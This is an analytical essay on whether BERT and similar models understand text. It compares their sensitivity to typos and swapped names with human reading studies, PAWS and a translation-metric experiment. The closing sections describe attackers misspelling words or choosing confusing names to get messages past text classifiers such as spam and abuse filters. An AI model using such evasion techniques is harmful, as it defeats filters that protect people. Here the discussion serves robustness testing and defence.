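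*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that exams written for people work because people misunderstand a subject in predictable ways, which the questions catch. A model that misunderstands in ways people don't can answer every question correctly without understanding the subject. A model that merges an ambassador with Newt Gingrich because the ambassador has been renamed Sam Rusnock seems to misunderstand in this way. If so, BERT's above-human score on SQuAD would tell us little about whether it reads as people do.

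This is a good reason to discount the high scores as evidence that BERT understands. Discounting them doesn't show that BERT lacks understanding, so it doesn't settle what the failures mean.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how well somebody uses it on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who does well in an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, and one who knows the subject but panics and does badly. The paper argues that inferring a lack of competence from a bad performance can be as naive as inferring competence from a good one.

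This defence is plausible for misspellings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization among the things that can affect a model's performance. BERT receives "inspird" as three unrelated pieces, not as letters, so some of its failures come from the form of the input rather than from how it processes the sentence.

The defence is weaker for names. "Sam Rusnock" is spelled correctly, and nothing obvious prevents BERT from using it. If we call the error a slip in performance, we need separate evidence that BERT has the ability, because otherwise we could excuse any failure this way.

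The preprint of *What's in a Name?* also reports a test of renaming people in SQuAD, using only questions that mention a person and up to ten new names for each. BERT's F1 went from 82.0 to 81.9. Changing names therefore had almost no effect on the model after fine-tuning on SQuAD, even though it had a large effect on the same pretrained model after fine-tuning on another task. SQuAD is easier in one respect, because the name occurs in both the question and the passage, so a model can find the right sentence by matching the two. But matching works equally well for any name, and treating names as interchangeable labels is a large part of having a generic idea of names.

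*Breaking BERT* also gives evidence that BERT uses context, even when its answers are unstable. The experiments left the names unchanged and replaced nearby words with synonyms that the models had rarely seen in training. The models then got 20.2% to 45.0% of the entities completely wrong and another 29.3% to 53.3% partly wrong. A model that recognised entities by their names alone would not have been affected. These rates come from a deliberate attack, so they don't apply to ordinary text.

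BERT's success at using context to distinguish "form" and "from" in Sperduti and Moreo's experiment is further evidence. They did not fine-tune BERT, and the sentences came from a collection outside its training data, so it can't have memorised them.

The claim that BERT has no generic idea of named entities is therefore too strong. The coreference experiment supports only the narrower claim that, in a BERT fine-tuned for that task, the particular name influences decisions that should depend on the rest of the text.

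### How people read damaged words

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against comparing models with an inflated view of human ability, a mistake that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". People also make errors, and a fair comparison has to count them.

As part of their typo experiment, Sun and colleagues showed ten people 100 film-review sentences for three seconds each and counted the sentences in which people noticed a typo. People noticed a single typo in about 16 of the 100 sentences when it was in the word that most influenced BERT, and in about 20 when it was in the least influential word. Sun and colleagues concluded that people and BERT are sensitive to different words.

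However, noticing a typo is different from understanding the sentence. Someone who reads "inspird" as "inspire" has understood the word despite missing the typo. A reader could also miss it by running out of time. At 255 words per minute, a normal speed, a person reads about 13 words in three seconds, and the sentence containing "inspird" has 14.

When the search could add up to five typos, the gap grew to 19 sentences against 41, but that comparison is unfair. The search stops as soon as BERT's prediction is wrong, which takes fewer typos when they are in influential words, so those sentences had fewer typos to notice.

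In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of thirty students as they read 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
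| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, though half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019) found much the same in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, where twenty young adults and twenty adults aged 65 or over understood the sentences normally but took longer to read them. A page from Cambridge's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit adds that people often don't notice such misspellings, which is another reason not to treat detection as a measure of understanding.

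People find words with wrong letters harder to read than words with swapped letters. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which people took three times as long to read text when dissimilar letters replaced the ones inside a word ("prkylem"), and they also understood less of it. Evidently people can't rely on context alone either.

*Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (Hahn, Bisk and colleagues, 2019) describes the human experiment most like reading comprehension. Sixteen people read twenty news articles with errors in 10% or 50% of the words, and after each article they chose which of four names completed a statement about it. Some articles had swapped letters ("innocetn") and others had real misspellings ("inocent"). The readers were right 72% of the time, compared with 70% for people who had read the same articles without errors in an earlier experiment.

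With only 320 answers, this experiment could easily have missed a drop of two or three points, the amount BERT lost when people retyped SQuAD questions. It would probably have detected a drop of 11 points, the amount BERT lost when 24% of the words had artificial typos. The articles had errors in 30% of their words on average, so people do seem to cope better than BERT, at least when many words have errors.

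People and BERT can be compared more closely on single words. In *Misspelled‐Word Reading Modulates Late Cortical Dynamics* (You, Saranpää and colleagues, 2025), 23 Finnish speakers saw a word with up to three wrong letters, then judged whether the intended word could begin a given sentence. Their accuracy was 86.4% with no wrong letters, 85.2% with one, 67.8% with two, and 49.9% with three, which is the same as guessing. In Li and colleagues' similar test with isolated words, BERT kept only 59% to 79% of its correct answers after one typo.

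One wrong letter made almost no difference to the Finnish readers, but it often reduced BERT's accuracy to near chance. The tasks and languages differ, though, and the Finnish misspellings were all pronounceable, which probably made them easier to read.

People need extra time to achieve this robustness. Rayner and colleagues' students looked at damaged sentences longer and went back to earlier words more often. BERT passes every input through the same fixed number of layers, so it can't add steps for a difficult sentence, and the extra difficulty can only appear as a worse answer. Warrington's and Hahn's participants also had an advantage that most models don't get, because they were told to expect errors, and Hahn's had two practice articles. For BERT, the nearest equivalent is fine-tuning on misspelled text.

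### Swaps that people overlook

People are less reliable with names than the comparison so far suggests. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, studied it in four experiments with 914 people. They warned participants that some questions had no answer and always offered that as an option.

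In one experiment, researchers later checked whether participants knew the correct names. Participants still fell for 52% of the altered questions for which they knew the name. People did slightly better when each answer could win or lose them 30 cents, falling for about 8 of the 20 altered questions instead of 9.6.

The Moses illusion, in which people overlook that the ark was Noah's, depends on the substituted name being similar to the original. Earlier researchers found that the illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead. One explanation is that people check only whether a name roughly fits. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that GPT-3-davinci-003, an early large language model, made the same error on 72% of questions of this type, though that result is now dated.

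### When should a name change the answer?

Moses and Noah are both biblical figures, so a test that rewarded models for ignoring names of the same type would reward the wrong answer here. How much a name should matter depends on what the rest of the text has settled. Suppose the words around a name make it 50 times as likely to be a person as a place, while the name alone makes a place five times as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, we can multiply the odds:

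50 × 1/5 = 10 to 1 in favour of a person.

The name has weakened the case for a person without changing the answer. If the context favours a person by only 2 to 1, the same name multiplies those odds by 1/5, making them 5 to 2 in favour of a place, and a good reader should change the answer. A reversal after a name swap is therefore an error only where the context is strong enough to outweigh the name. In many news sentences it isn't. For example, the annotators expected a person where the missing word was "Italy".

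Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS* to test swaps that change a sentence's meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but differ in meaning. To make such pairs, a program labels the words of a real sentence by part of speech and its names by type, then swaps items with the same label and keeps the most natural-sounding result. Five people judged whether each pair had the same meaning, and the dataset includes only pairs on which at least four agreed.

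BERT fine-tuned on ordinary question pairs from Quora scored over 90% on other such pairs, but only 33% on the *PAWS* pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those *PAWS* pairs have the same meaning, so a program that always answered "same" would have scored nearly as high.

The training data explains much of this. Among the 400,000 Quora pairs, only about 1,000 consist of the same words in a different order, and 80% of those have the same meaning, so ignoring word order works well on that dataset. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 *PAWS* pairs to the training data, BERT's score on *PAWS* rose to 85%, and it did no worse on ordinary questions. A simpler model that only counts words failed to learn from the same examples.

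So BERT was able to learn the distinction once its training required it. This is some of the best evidence that a failure doesn't prove a permanent inability, though it doesn't show that BERT had the ability before the extra training.

In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested translation metrics, a different use of language models. These programs score a machine translation, usually by comparing it with a human translation, called the reference. The researchers had GPT-5.5 replace names in the references with others of the same type, so that a painting by Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso. They then scored the same machine translation against both the original and altered references. An error in the reference might reasonably lower the translation's score or leave it unchanged, but shouldn't raise it.

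| Metric | How it works | Translations that scored higher with the wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | counts shared runs of characters | 98% |
| BERTScore | compares vectors from a language model | 95% |
| UniTE | trained to predict human ratings | 65% |
| xCOMET | trained to predict human ratings | 27% |
| MetricX | trained to predict human ratings | 23% |

When the researchers swapped the fewest names, the rates for xCOMET and MetricX rose to 38% and 30%. Wrong names also reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of translation systems.

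xCOMET and MetricX gave lower scores on average when the names were wrong, so Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that no metric detects a swapped name. Their result for chrF is hard to believe. If a translation correctly contains "Vicente Siso", removing that name from the reference should lower chrF, because the two texts then share fewer characters. Yet chrF rose by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale, and by 49 when the fewest names changed. We would expect this pattern if GPT-5.5 had altered text close to the machine translations instead of the human references. The other metrics scored the same altered texts, so their rates are uncertain as well.

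The researchers also gave the references to a translation model, Qwen3.5-27B. Wrong names changed its translations by 1.4 points on a measure of editing, compared with 23 to 25 for other kinds of error. The researchers take this as a sign that the model discounts wrong names. But copying one wrong name into a long sentence would change only a word or two, so we can't tell from the small figure how often the model copied it.

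### Errors that happen by accident

The Bombay group proposed reporting stability alongside accuracy for every model, which is useful as long as testers also report how many names they tried. Stability also needs to be paired with a measure of how often the answer changes when it should, because a model that ignores word order would be perfectly stable when New York and Florida swap positions, even if the correct answer changes.

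Neither measure shows which people the errors affect. Suppose a hospital used a model to remove patients' names from records before sharing them. If the model missed names as often as BERT did in the news articles, it would leave words from Vietnamese names in the records about eight times as often as words from names like those originally in the articles.

Errors that come from particular pairings of a name and a sentence should even out over many documents, but a disadvantage shared by a whole group of names persists because a person's name stays the same from one document to the next. To find this disadvantage, testers have to report results separately for names of different origins, chosen to match the people the system will serve.

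A test of accidental misspellings should likewise use the mistakes that the system's users make, at the rate they make them. Sun and colleagues describe their typos as inadvertent and realistic, but their program searched for harmful ones, so their results are more useful as a measure of what an attacker could achieve.

### Errors that people make on purpose

A spammer wants a filter to misread a message that people can still read correctly. Misspelling works well for this because people tolerate it so well. In Hahn and colleagues' study, readers could answer questions about articles in which up to half the words were wrong. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, a well-chosen one-letter misspelling roughly halved BERT's accuracy on film reviews. The same weakness threatens any text classifier that people want to get past, including filters for abuse and fraud.

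Attackers can only alter a message so much, though. In a study by You and colleagues, participants struggled once two letters in a word were wrong, so a heavily disguised message may be unreadable to the people it is meant for. A test for deliberate errors should therefore search for the most harmful changes that people can still understand. It should also run with the system's defences switched on, since a real attacker would face them.

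Names can also be part of an attack, because anyone can choose a name for a company or an online account that is meant to confuse a language model.

Defences against attackers can harm people who misspell words by accident. A filter that treated any misspelling as suspicious would catch more disguised spam, but it would also block more honest messages from people writing in a second language.
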